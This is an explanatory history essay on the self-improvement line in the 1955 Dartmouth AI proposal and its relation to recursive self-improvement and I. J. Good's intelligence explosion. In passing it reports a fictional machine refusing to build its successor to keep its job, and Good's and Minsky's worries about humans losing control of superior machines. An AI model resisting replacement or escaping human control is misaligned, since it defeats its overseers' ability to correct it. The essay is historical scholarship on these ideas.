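# The Dartmouth Proposal's Line on Self-Improvement and Its Link to Recursive Self-Improvement

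## What does the 1955 proposal say about self-improvement?

The Dartmouth proposal, a funding request that four American researchers sent to the Rockefeller Foundation in the late summer of 1955, lists self-improvement among the problems to study. The researchers thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. They wanted to bring a small group of scientists to Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, for a summer's work on what they called "artificial intelligence", which became the name of the field. Many histories count the resulting 1956 workshop as the field's beginning.

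The 1955 proposal uses the term "self-improvement" but not "recursive self-improvement" or "intelligence explosion." Self-improvement is any process by which a machine improves its own later performance, from adjusting a few numbers to rewriting its program. It is recursive when the machine also gets better at improving itself, so that each round can help the next. "Intelligence explosion" is the British mathematician I. J. Good's term for the runaway growth he expected once machines could design better machines than people can.

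### The request

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for money for a two-month, ten-man study in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and had helped design the IBM 701, an early large-scale computer. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information. McCarthy later wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that he was spending the summer of 1955 in Rochester's department at IBM when the two of them persuaded Minsky and Shannon to join.

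The 1955 proposal asked for $13,500, mostly for salaries: $1,200 for each of six faculty members and $700 for each of two graduate students. The rest covered travel, rent, a secretary and contingencies. (The items in the online text add up to only $13,000, so the estimate contains an error.) The proposal based the study on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It then listed seven "aspects of the artificial intelligence problem": automatic computers, programming a computer to use a language, neuron nets, the theory of the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstractions, and randomness and creativity.

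### Item 5, sentence by sentence

The entry on self-improvement, item 5, has three sentences and 41 words. Only the entry on abstractions is shorter.

The proposal's section on self-improvement opens with a guess: "Probably a truly intelligent machine will carry out activities" that "may best be described as self-improvement". "Probably" weakens the forecast, and "may best be described as" weakens the label, since the authors did not insist that self-improvement was the right word for these activities. They presented self-improvement as something a machine that is already truly intelligent would do. They did not write that a machine would become intelligent by improving itself, though nothing in their wording rules that out.

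Item 5 of the Dartmouth proposal then continues, "Some schemes for doing this have been proposed and are worth further study." The proposal names no researcher, machine or publication for these schemes. Under item 3, on neuron nets, it credits Uttley, Rashevsky and his group, Farley and Clark, Pitts and McCulloch, Minsky, and Rochester and Holland. Under item 4, on the size of a calculation, it credits Shannon and McCarthy with partial results. Four other items also contain no names, but the proposal doesn't refer to unidentified existing schemes in any of those.

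The entry ends, "It seems likely that this question can be studied abstractly as well." Item 5 doesn't actually state a question, but "this question" probably means how to make a machine improve itself, and "abstractly" presumably means by theory, apart from any particular scheme. The proposal doesn't describe what a theory of self-improvement would involve. Item 4 gives some idea of a theoretical treatment of efficient calculation, explaining why a measure of efficiency would need a theory of the complexity of functions.

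The Dartmouth proposal mentions self-improvement once outside item 5, in its opening paragraph. There it promises an attempt to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then "reserved for humans", and "improve themselves". This is a research aim, whereas item 5 is a forecast qualified by "probably". The opening paragraph gives self-improvement the same standing as language or concept formation, and adds that a well-chosen group of ten men could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a single summer.

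Neither passage discusses how fast a machine might improve, or whether one improvement would make the next one easier. The Dartmouth proposal does not raise the possibility of a machine surpassing human ability by improving itself, and it mentions no danger. Its closest comparison with people is the phrase about problems reserved for humans, which is a separate aim in the same list. Its only remark on what was holding machines back is in item 1, which gives the main obstacle as people's inability to write good enough programs and puts less weight on the computers' speed and memory.

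After the seven shared problems, the proposal includes a statement from each of the four authors on the research he planned to do. Shannon wrote about information theory and brain models, Minsky about a machine that learns by trial and error, Rochester about originality, and McCarthy about language. None of the statements contains the word "self-improvement."

### Versions, authors and date

Some readers of item 5 have not seen those statements. The original typescript ran to 17 pages and a title page, and the archives at Dartmouth and Stanford hold copies. *AI Magazine* reprinted part of it for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, as McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (2006), *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. For brevity, the editors kept the proposal itself and the authors' short biographies but dropped the budget and all four research statements.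 The reprint keeps the wording of item 5 but omits the document's best context for it, the descriptions of what each author meant to work on.

The fuller text online has the opposite problem of containing extra material. McCarthy reformatted this version himself, according to UMBC ebiquity's entry for the proposal, and it ends with a list of people interested in the subject. The list must be later than the proposal, since it includes people who "participated in or visited" the workshop. This version is also the source of a well-known definition that equates artificial intelligence with machine behavior that people would call intelligent in a human. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, quotes the definition alongside the proposal's opening but notes that her husband's copy did not have it. So the definition is no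 guide to what the authors meant by "truly intelligent" in 1955.

Writers often give McCarthy sole credit for the proposal. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began*, on a page headed 1956, describes the founding conjecture as something "he stated" in "his proposal". Hertog (2026), in the college's alumni magazine, also attributes to McCarthy a sentence from Minsky's research statement about having a model machine nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956. The proposal calls the seven aspects "collectively formulated problems", and none of them is signed. McCarthy may well have drafted item 5, or Minsky may have, but the document doesn't show who did, so it doesn't support the claim that "McCarthy predicted self-improving machines".

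The line on self-improvement dates from 1955. The proposal is dated 31 August of that year, and according to Grace Solomonoff, its authors sent it on 2 September. Anyone who dates the line to 1956 is using the year of the workshop, which took place the following summer.

### The summer of 1956

In a letter of 30 November 1955, Robert Morison, the Rockefeller Foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The group nonetheless met for about eight weeks, from roughly 18 June to 17 August. Only three people stayed throughout: McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, a University of Chicago graduate then working for the Technical Research Group, a New York firm. Between three and eight people attended on a typical day. The philosopher James Moor (2006) writes in *The Dartmouth College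 Artificial Intelligence Conference* that participants worked on their own projects and reached no agreement on a general theory of learning.

In May 1956 McCarthy wrote to Morison that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalizations, which is closer to item 6 of the proposal, on abstractions, than to item 5, on self-improvement. He warned that the plan might change once everyone had arrived. In August he tried and failed to interest the others in chess as a joint project.

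The subject did come up, however, and the best evidence is a paper that circulated at the workshop, Ray Solomonoff's *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956). It describes a machine that learns arithmetic from worked examples, which are laid out as digits in a grid. The machine looks for small patterns of digits that predict a missing one, scores each pattern by how useful it has been, and builds new patterns out of those with high scores. Solomonoff wrote that the machine was "particularly adapted to work on the problem of improving itself". His reason was that in a richer version the rules for making new patterns would often be patterns of the same kind, so the machine could work on its rules in the way it worked on arithmetic. This would improve the machine's way of learning as well as its answers. He also thought that a version that used probabilities could modify its own methods of prediction,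 because how well a new method works is itself a matter of probability.

This was only a plan, since the machine he described in detail could learn only the most elementary arithmetic, and he left the richer version for future work. The exact words his colleagues saw are also not entirely certain, because the typeset paper includes his later corrections and comments. *The Dartmouth AI Archives*, the online collection of his papers, lists the August typescript separately from a corrected copy of December 1956.

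Three of the proposal's four authors, McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, heard Solomonoff's first talk on this work on 10 July. According to his notes, Shannon suggested simulating the machine by hand, McCarthy worried about how long its searches would take, and Minsky was happy to add special-purpose mechanisms. None of the reactions he noted was about self-improvement. Grace Solomonoff reports that Minsky and her husband had many discussions that summer about the paper, which she says was about how machines could "improve themselves". The discussions are well attested, since Minsky later credited Solomonoff's ideas with turning him away from neural nets. The description of the paper is hers, however, and she uses "improve themselves" broadly. Her later biography, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), describes the same paper as being about machines that improve themselves "by induction",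 through learning from examples.

Two notes from the time concern McCarthy. Trenchard More, a mathematician who took Rochester's place for three weeks, wrote in the fifth week that McCarthy was increasingly interested in "writing a program that will write programs", as Hertog quotes him. Such a program need not rewrite itself, but the two ideas are closely related. In the other note, which Grace Solomonoff reproduces, Ray Solomonoff objected that if McCarthy's machine worked within one particular system of formal logic, it would learn only about that system, and "such rules about program improvement" would probably not help it with, say, trigonometric identities. The objection makes little sense unless McCarthy had been talking about a machine that finds rules for improving programs. The note is too short to show whether those programs included the machine's own.

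The workshop often discussed self-improvement, if the term includes any program that gets better with practice. Arthur Samuel of IBM talked about his checkers program on 6 August, and Solomonoff noted that Samuel cared much more about the learning problem than about checkers. Two days later Alex Bernstein, also of IBM, suggested that a chess program could learn by changing its weights until it would have chosen the winning player's moves. As far as the notes show, neither man connected this with item 5, and no published account describes a session on that item.

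McCarthy doesn't mention self-improvement in his recollections. He wrote *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) without looking at documents, and remembered asking for $15,000 but no real joint work and no report on the summer. In his 2006 account he focused on Newell and Simon's theorem-proving program, Bernstein's chess program and Minsky's idea for a geometry prover, and warned that he remembered well only what had touched his own interests. Chao and Aggarwal's notes on a talk he gave that July, in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), list much the same topics. The omission doesn't show much, because More's note shows McCarthy absorbed in programs that write programs, surely one of his own interests, and he left that out of all three accounts too.

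The surviving papers may contain more about self-improvement. *Directory of Box A*, an inventory of part of Ray Solomonoff's collection, lists his notes on seven days between 23 July and 15 August, More's report on the fifth and sixth weeks, and papers by Minsky and McCarthy. It lists no such daily notes for many other days of the workshop. It also lists Solomonoff's copy of the proposal, with his notes in the margins.

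## What did the authors mean by self-improvement?

Neither the research statements attached to the proposal nor McCarthy's later recollections of the workshop explain item 5. An explanation may survive elsewhere in the four authors' papers. Without one, readers have to infer the meaning from what the authors and the people around them had written by 1956, and the most direct evidence there is a paper on chess.

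### Shannon's self-improving chess program

Shannon had used almost the same word five years before the proposal, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The paper explained how a computer could choose moves with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. In Shannon's example, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn costs half a point, and each legal move a side has beyond its opponent's adds 0.1. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and picks the move that does best against the opponent's strongest replies.

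He wrote that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes, so the only way to improve its play was to improve the program. He and others had thought about a program "which is self-improving", which seemed possible, but the methods so far did "not seem to be very practical". One possibility was a higher-level program that would change the terms and coefficients of the evaluation function based on the results of past games. It could make small variations and keep the values that won most often.

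For example, suppose the program must choose between two moves. Move A wins a pawn but leaves the program with four fewer legal moves than its opponent. Move B wins nothing but leaves it with five more. The weights, 1 for a pawn and 0.1 for mobility, are Shannon's, and the other numbers are invented.

- With a mobility weight of 0.1, A scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so the machine plays A.
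- With a mobility weight of 0.15, A scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and B scores 0.75, so it plays B.

The higher-level program runs 100 games with each weight to find out which is better. If the machine wins 48 games at 0.1 and 55 at 0.15, the higher-level program keeps 0.15. It might then try 0.2, get only 51 wins, return to 0.15 and move on to the penalty for doubled pawns.

The machine now plays better chess, but it still adjusts itself by the same rule: change one weight by 0.05, play 100 games, and keep the change if wins rise. After a thousand rounds, the rule would be no better at finding improvements than it was at the start. The rule is also unreliable, because a gap of seven wins in 100 games could easily be luck. For the improvement to become recursive, the program would also have to change the rule, for instance by switching to smaller steps or longer trials if those worked better.

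Shannon didn't say why the known methods were impractical, but his timings suggest a reason. He estimated that his simplest program, looking three moves ahead, would need more than 16 minutes for a move and ten hours for its half of a 40-move game. At that speed 100 games would take 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks of continuous computing to test a single value of a single weight. (He also described a more selective program that he expected to play at roughly human speed.)

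Some modern writers would not call this self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, reserves "true self-improvement" for systems that inspect and rewrite their own logic, heuristics or learning algorithms, and treats tuning parameters in a fixed design as standard machine learning. Shannon's higher-level program mostly tunes parameters, though it could also change which features of a position count. So at least one of the proposal's authors was willing to use the word for something quite modest.

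### Learning as rising success

Three years later, in *Computers and Automata* (1953), Shannon offered a rough definition of learning. Under it, a machine is learning to adapt to a class of environments if a chosen measure of its success, taken over short periods, tends to rise over time. His example was a chess machine that wins more often over time, where the environments are the opponents it meets. The definition covers only results, so it can apply to a program that adjusts a single weight as well as one that rewrites itself completely.

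Shannon's maze-solving mouse improved itself in a limited sense, using about 110 relays. An electromagnet under the floor moved the mouse, which searched the maze by trial and error until it reached the "food box". On a second run, it went straight there from any square it had already visited. If someone moved the partitions, it tried other directions and revised its memory. It stored the route, but its way of exploring stayed the same. According to *The Man-Machines*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, he later described the device to a former teacher as a demonstration of trial-and-error problem solving and memory.

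The 1953 article also contains a good match for item 5's remark that people had already proposed some schemes. Among the "many methods that have been suggested" for building learning into game machines, Shannon listed four:

- trial and error, keeping what succeeds and dropping what fails
- imitation of a more successful opponent
- teaching, by approval and disapproval or by telling the machine what its mistakes were
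- self-analysis, in which the machine studies its own mistakes and tries to devise general principles

Self-analysis comes closest to the everyday sense of self-improvement, because the machine diagnoses its own faults instead of relying on chance, an opponent or a teacher. Shannon didn't describe how self-analysis would work. He compared learning game-players in general to the weather, which Mark Twain said everybody talks about but nobody does anything about.

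### What each author planned to study

The authors approached self-improvement differently in their 1955 research statements. Shannon wanted to build a series of brain models, each matched to an environment, starting with simple and indifferent surroundings and working up to activities such as proving theorems or playing chess. This follows from his definition of learning, in which a machine's achievement depends on how broad and complex a class of environments it can adapt to. But the researcher, not an earlier model, designs each new model in the series.

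Minsky began with a machine that learns by trial and error from signals of success and failure. He thought such a machine would make only "painfully slow" progress in a complicated environment unless it had, or could develop, a way of forming abstractions from what it sensed. It would also need abstractions about its own actions, tied to the changes those actions caused. With both, it would tend to build an internal model of its environment and try out solutions there before experimenting in the real world. A machine that developed its own abstractions would therefore become faster at learning, which Shannon's higher-level program could not do. The model in this plan is of the environment, however. Minsky described a machine improving its model of itself in a 1966 article.

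Rochester asked how a machine could show originality. He borrowed a theory from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, in which the brain builds little "engines" that simulate the world and predict what an action will do. If every reasonable attempt at a problem fails, the engine is wrong, and the thinker has to try modifications until one works. In computing terms, the stored program has rules for the problem, "but the rules are slightly wrong". Blind changes would not fix them. If a computer executed a random number as an instruction once every 10,000 steps, Rochester expected chaos and, before long, a forbidden operation or a stop. He wanted randomness guided by some foresight, partly to overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". A program that did this might get past the limits of the person who wrote it, but the idea fits the proposal's separate item on randomness and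 creativity at least as well as the one on self-improvement.

McCarthy planned to design an artificial language that machines could use on problems "requiring conjecture and self-reference". He noted that English speakers can refer to themselves and make statements about their progress on a problem they are working on, and that no existing formal language allowed this. He hoped that a machine using his language could learn to play games well. A machine that can state that its method isn't working has part of what it needs to replace the method, but McCarthy did not propose that it should do so.

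### Other schemes the authors may have known

By 1955 people outside the group had also proposed schemes that item 5 could refer to. In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician, suggested that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it, since that would be easier than writing an adult mind. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, so a person would choose the improvements in the machine's ability to learn. But Turing also expected that machines would soon modify their own programs after observing the results of their behavior. He thought an educated machine might discover some of its own rules for reasoning, such as which of two methods to prefer. He said it was not a paradox for a machine's rules to change, because only lesser rules change and the rules that fully describe the machine stay fixed.

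Shannon probably knew of Turing's proposal for a child machine. Gleick (2011) recounts that Shannon and Turing talked in 1943 about whether machines could learn to think, and the piece that ran just before Shannon's in 1953 lists Turing's 1950 article in its bibliography. None of this shows that the authors had the child machine in mind when they wrote item 5.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, had built the homeostat, a device that, whenever a disturbance pushed it out of its safe range, changed its internal connections at random until it was stable again. In 1952 he published an article on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. His name is on the post-workshop list of interested people at the end of the online proposal. Shannon and McCarthy also included an article by him in *Automata Studies*, a volume they edited and published in 1956.

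The best documented link is to the mathematician John von Neumann, because Shannon reviewed his models of self-reproducing machines in 1953. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, von Neumann was interested in reproduction and evolution as a way to get automata complex enough to solve real problems. In a posthumously published passage quoted in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he argued that automata below a critical size could build only simpler ones, while those above it could build successors "more complex and of higher potentialities". Such a machine would improve on itself by building a better one. Shannon's article doesn't establish that he knew this argument.

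Arthur Samuel's checkers program is the scheme most like Shannon's sketch. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) credits Shannon with the general method. Samuel gave the program an incomplete and partly redundant list of features, without their correct weights, and let it choose among them and adjust the weights. After eight or ten hours of machine play, it had learned to play better than he did. Samuel set the goal himself. If he had reversed the sign on the value of pieces, the program would have become better at "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

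Samuel also described a simpler method in which one improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the program looks three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and saves the resulting score for the position. If it later meets that position at the end of another three-move search, the saved score covers three further moves, so the new score reflects a search six moves ahead. The program saves that score too, and later searches can build on it. The gains accumulate even though the procedure for saving and looking up scores never changes.

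It is less certain whether the authors knew of Samuel's learning work in August 1955. Samuel and Rochester both worked for IBM, and Rochester was McCarthy's host that summer, so they could easily have heard of it. But the evidence of contact comes from the workshop a year later, and the list of interested people omits Samuel even though he had spoken at the workshop.

### Three readings of item 5

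On the most modest reading, self-improvement means learning from experience. Shannon's chess paper supports this directly, since he called a program self-improving if it adjusted its evaluation function after playing games. Minsky's trial-and-error learner fits too. But McCarthy and colleagues had already included learning in their founding conjecture, which covers "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". If self-improvement were just learning, they would hardly have needed a separate item for it, or the "probably" in their forecast. This counts against the modest reading but doesn't refute it, because the proposal's seven items overlap elsewhere, as when concept formation comes up under both neuron nets and abstractions.

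A stronger reading is that the machine would revise its own program. People in the field were discussing this by 1953. In the article that ran just before Shannon's, the British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes complained that existing learning programs could learn only the kinds of thing their programmers had foreseen. A general learning program, he wrote, would presumably "modify and extend itself" as it learned. Computers already had the means to do this, and the hard part was writing a program that used them. This reading also fits item 1 of the proposal, since a machine that improved its own program would get around the limits of human programmers described there. It fits McCarthy's interest in programs that write programs too, although the record of that interest comes from the following summer. The evidence is good but indirect, since none of the four authors tied the idea to the word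 "self-improvement" in these texts.

The most ambitious reading is that the machine would improve the part of itself that makes the improvements. The best evidence for it is McCarthy's theoretical paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, which considers problems for which a machine can test whether a proposed answer is right. A machine can solve any such problem that has an answer by trying every possibility in order, but McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. He wanted a machine that would search more cleverly. He defined an "action scheme", a rule that takes the machine's current estimates of which theories are valid and relevant and computes new estimates, possibly an answer, and a new action scheme.

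The new scheme can in turn compute its own replacement. McCarthy's design therefore lets the rule in charge change, unlike Shannon's chess program, where a fixed rule adjusts the player. McCarthy wanted the machine's procedures to be general and "improvable by the methods built into the machine". The paper deals only with abstract machines, without experiments or computers, so it is a plausible example of what the proposal meant by studying the question "abstractly".

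McCarthy gave no method for making each action scheme better than the last, and he recalled in 1982 that the idea had not seemed promising even at the time. He wrote the paper in the summer of 1952 and elaborated it somewhat before publishing it in 1956, so the passage on action schemes may be later than the first draft. He did discuss the paper's ideas with Minsky and Shannon, so three of the proposal's four authors had probably met some version of them. This shows that the group could conceive of improving the improver by about 1955, but not that item 5 refers to it. Shannon, who used "self-improving" in a much plainer sense, is still the only one of the four who clearly used the word before the proposal and said what it covered.

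## How close does the line come to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion?

Item 5 of the Dartmouth proposal matches only the first half of Good's argument. Both start with a machine that is already intelligent and expect it to make improvements. Good also argued that the improvements would become a runaway process and leave people far behind, which the Dartmouth proposal does not claim.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only one paragraph for the argument. It has four steps:

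1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

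The third step is fairly solid. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design. Because it far surpasses people at design, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. The fourth step is weaker. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements could get smaller each time, so Good had not established that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

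Self-improvement in the strict sense, which item 5 describes, plays only a small part in Good's intelligence explosion, because his machines mostly design other machines. He offered it as a backup route, to answer an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that even an egotistical machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

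Good also replied to the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine with human intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment. But if people could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He gave no calculation. If he was right, the "truly intelligent" machine of item 5 would be only a short step from an ultraintelligent one.

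### What item 5 leaves out

Good's conclusion depends on three conditions that item 5 doesn't mention:

- **Ability above the human level.** The Dartmouth authors wrote about a "truly intelligent" machine, which could be no cleverer than a person.
- **Improvement that feeds further improvement.** Shannon's self-improving chess program would have become better at chess but no better at adjusting itself.
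- **Gains that do not die away.** Even when each improvement helps with the next, the next one may be smaller.

The result of repeated self-improvement depends heavily on the size of the gains. In a hypothetical example, a machine's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of ability, and each later round adds k times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is 10 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k), or 10 × n when k is 1.

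| Rounds completed | Total gain, k = 0.5 | Total gain, k = 1 | Total gain, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 10 | just under 20 | 100 | 259.6 |
| 20 | just under 20 | 200 | 1,866.9 |

With k = 0.5, the total approaches 20 points but never passes it. With k = 1 the machine grows steadily, and with k = 1.2 its growth accelerates. The machine improves itself in every round in all three cases, so item 5's forecast could come true with any of these values, but only k = 1.2 looks like Good's explosion.

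Being cleverer than people doesn't determine k either. Suppose the best human scores 100 and the machine starts at 300. With k = 0.5, it would reach 310 after one round and level off at 320. It would far surpass any human and could always find another improvement, but there would be no explosion.

The example also measures gains per round, and the rounds could take longer and longer. Suppose k is 1.2, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes twice as long as the last. The fifth round then adds 20.7 points over 16 years, or about 1.3 points a year, compared with 10 in the first year. An explosion in Good's sense therefore needs improvements that stay large and arrive quickly.

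Work by Minsky, who co-wrote the proposal, offers one reason to expect shrinking gains, although he wasn't writing about Good. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), he examined hill-climbing, in which a program tries small changes, moves in the direction that raises its score most, and repeats. Such a program can get stuck on a minor peak. Minsky thought that on hard problems it would more often fail to find any significant peak, because most small changes make no difference to the score and so give it no direction to follow. A machine that relied on this method to improve itself could soon run out of gains. But he expected intelligent machines to combine many methods, and a machine that could switch to a better one might keep improving. His analysis applies to hill-climbing and doesn't put a general limit on k.

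### Good's argument before 1965

Good had published part of his idea four years before the Dartmouth proposal. In a 1951 review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he wrote that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior if it "could do its own programming". Item 5 of the proposal doesn't link a machine's work on itself to its overtaking people. But in that 1951 sentence Good wrote only about machines overtaking people, and didn't predict runaway growth afterward.

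Good had added the runaway growth by 17 December 1958, when he lectured at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM printed the lecture in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said that once people had built a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. People would leave all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

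Good expected the change to be sudden. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". There would then be very little time between having no very good machines and having a great many exceedingly good ones. For this reason he especially valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988. (The guess assumed that someone would succeed within a century, which he considered more likely than not.)

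Eight pages before the passage on the explosion, the lecture defines something very close to recursive self-improvement. Good said that an organization with an aim is learning if it changes its procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those changes is also a procedure, which he called "type II". In "learning of type II", the organization improves that method, and he allowed for higher types beyond it. In Shannon's chess program, type II learning would change the rule for adjusting the weights. Good didn't connect this with the explosion, which he described as machines designing machines.

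In the 1965 paper, Good cited three earlier works for the intelligence explosion, all his own: the 1951 review, the IBM lecture, and a 1962 chapter, "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence". He based the 1965 paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the first draft in April 1963.

### McCarthy and Minsky move closer to the idea

Two of the proposal's authors later wrote things much closer to Good's argument than item 5 is. McCarthy's "Programs with Common Sense", presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, lists features that a system would need to develop human-level intelligence. One is that nearly all of its behavior should be improvable, including the means of improvement: "the improving mechanism should be improvable". This is the recursive part of recursive self-improvement, stated as a design requirement. McCarthy did not predict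 that such a system would improve at an accelerating rate, and the level he had in mind was human.

He also did not plan to start with this requirement. He said that early versions of his program, the "advice taker", would rely mainly on being told things. A person should be able to tell the program to make a particular improvement while knowing little about how it worked inside. The improvements would at first come from people, who he hoped could later tell the program how to learn from experience.

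Minsky went further only gradually. In 1961 he wrote that the world was about to enter an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate. He then declined to guess about the future and didn't suggest that machines would come to dominate by improving themselves.

In a September 1966 article, excerpted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, Minsky speculated about how programs might come to improve themselves. He wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one. Given a model of its own workings, it could then treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. Minsky thought the programs of the day were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve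 only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had written programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin.

He left open whether people could keep "some sort of control" of the machines, or would even want to. He was sure that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change what people do and hope for. The passage uses the proposal's term, self-improvement, and adds speed, superiority to humans and the problem of control, which are all in Good's writing but not in item 5.

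Minsky's 1961 paper suggests that one of his two requirements would not be enough without the other. It points out that a device that can only tell which of two attempts is better is no improvement on trying every possibility. The program also needs some way to use its partial successes to decide what to try next. In the 1966 account, the program would have to get that guidance from understanding its own workings, and the excerpt doesn't explain how it would come to understand them.

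The 1966 passage is the strongest link between the proposal's authors and the intelligence explosion, but it is weak evidence of what they meant in 1955. Minsky wrote it 11 years after the proposal and a year after Good's paper came out, and he may not have expected self-improvement to be explosive in 1955.

### Did the proposal influence Good?

Some later accounts link the proposal to Good, but there is no direct evidence that he had read it. The proposal came too late to be a source for his 1951 remark, though it could have been one for the intelligence explosion, which he described three years after the proposal.

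Good is not on the list of people interested in artificial intelligence that McCarthy drew up after the Dartmouth workshop. The list was not restricted to Americans, since it includes W. Ross Ashby and Donald MacKay, two researchers in England. But McCarthy and colleagues invited others to write in and promised a revised list soon, so Good's absence shows only that he was not on this version.

The references in his 1965 paper don't include the proposal either. Good listed only works he mentioned in the text, and he could easily have read an unpublished funding request without citing it. The three works he cited for the explosion are better evidence, since they show he regarded the idea as his own.

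Good knew the work of people connected with Dartmouth. His IBM lecture cites a 1956 paper by Rochester, John Holland and two colleagues, who used a computer to test a theory of how groups of brain cells form concepts. These appear to be the experiments Rochester had described in the proposal as still in progress. Good also credited John Backus of IBM, who is on McCarthy's list, for some of his information about the Teddington symposium. By 1965 he was citing Shannon, Minsky, Samuel's checkers program and *Automata Studies*. He could have heard about the proposal from any of several people. He cited none of this work in support of the intelligence explosion.

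The most suggestive parallel is with McCarthy's 1958 paper. McCarthy called for an improvable improving mechanism at the Teddington symposium in late November, and Good described type II learning at IBM about three weeks later. Good mentioned the symposium in his lecture, but in connection with talks by Frank Rosenblatt and Warren McCulloch. He may have heard about McCarthy's paper or arrived at the idea independently. If he did borrow it, his source was a paper McCarthy wrote three years after the proposal.

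Good and the Dartmouth authors also had a source in common in Alan Turing. Good had worked with him on codebreaking during the war, and Shannon had talked with him about thinking machines in 1943. In his 1950 article, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size but keeps growing if the pile is large enough. Turing asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", so that one idea would lead to more and more. The two cases correspond to k below 1 and k above 1 in the toy calculation, and Good's terms "critical size" and "explosion" fit the comparison.

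Von Neumann described a similar threshold for machines that build other machines, a critical size above which he wrote that the process could become "explosive". He was describing complexity, though, and a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent. The passage with the word "explosive" was not published until 1966, but von Neumann had published a shorter version of the idea in 1951, in the proceedings of a conference on the brain. Rochester cited that volume in his research statement for Dartmouth, though for a different paper. The idea of a threshold beyond which machines could produce better machines was therefore in print before the proposal, and both Good and the Dartmouth authors could have read it in that volume.

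## How have later writers used the line?

Later writers on machine intelligence have rarely discussed item 5. The clearest exception is a 2007 paper by the American researcher J. Storrs Hall, who quoted all three sentences and placed them at the start of a long record of failure. Histories of the intelligence explosion tend to begin with Good or Turing. Even Ray Solomonoff, who stayed at Dartmouth for the whole summer, wrote about self-improving machines in 1985 without citing the proposal.

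### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the history of the field into seven milestones, six of them still to come.

| Milestone | Description | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
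| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | Problem solving near the human level in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that | About 11 years after F |

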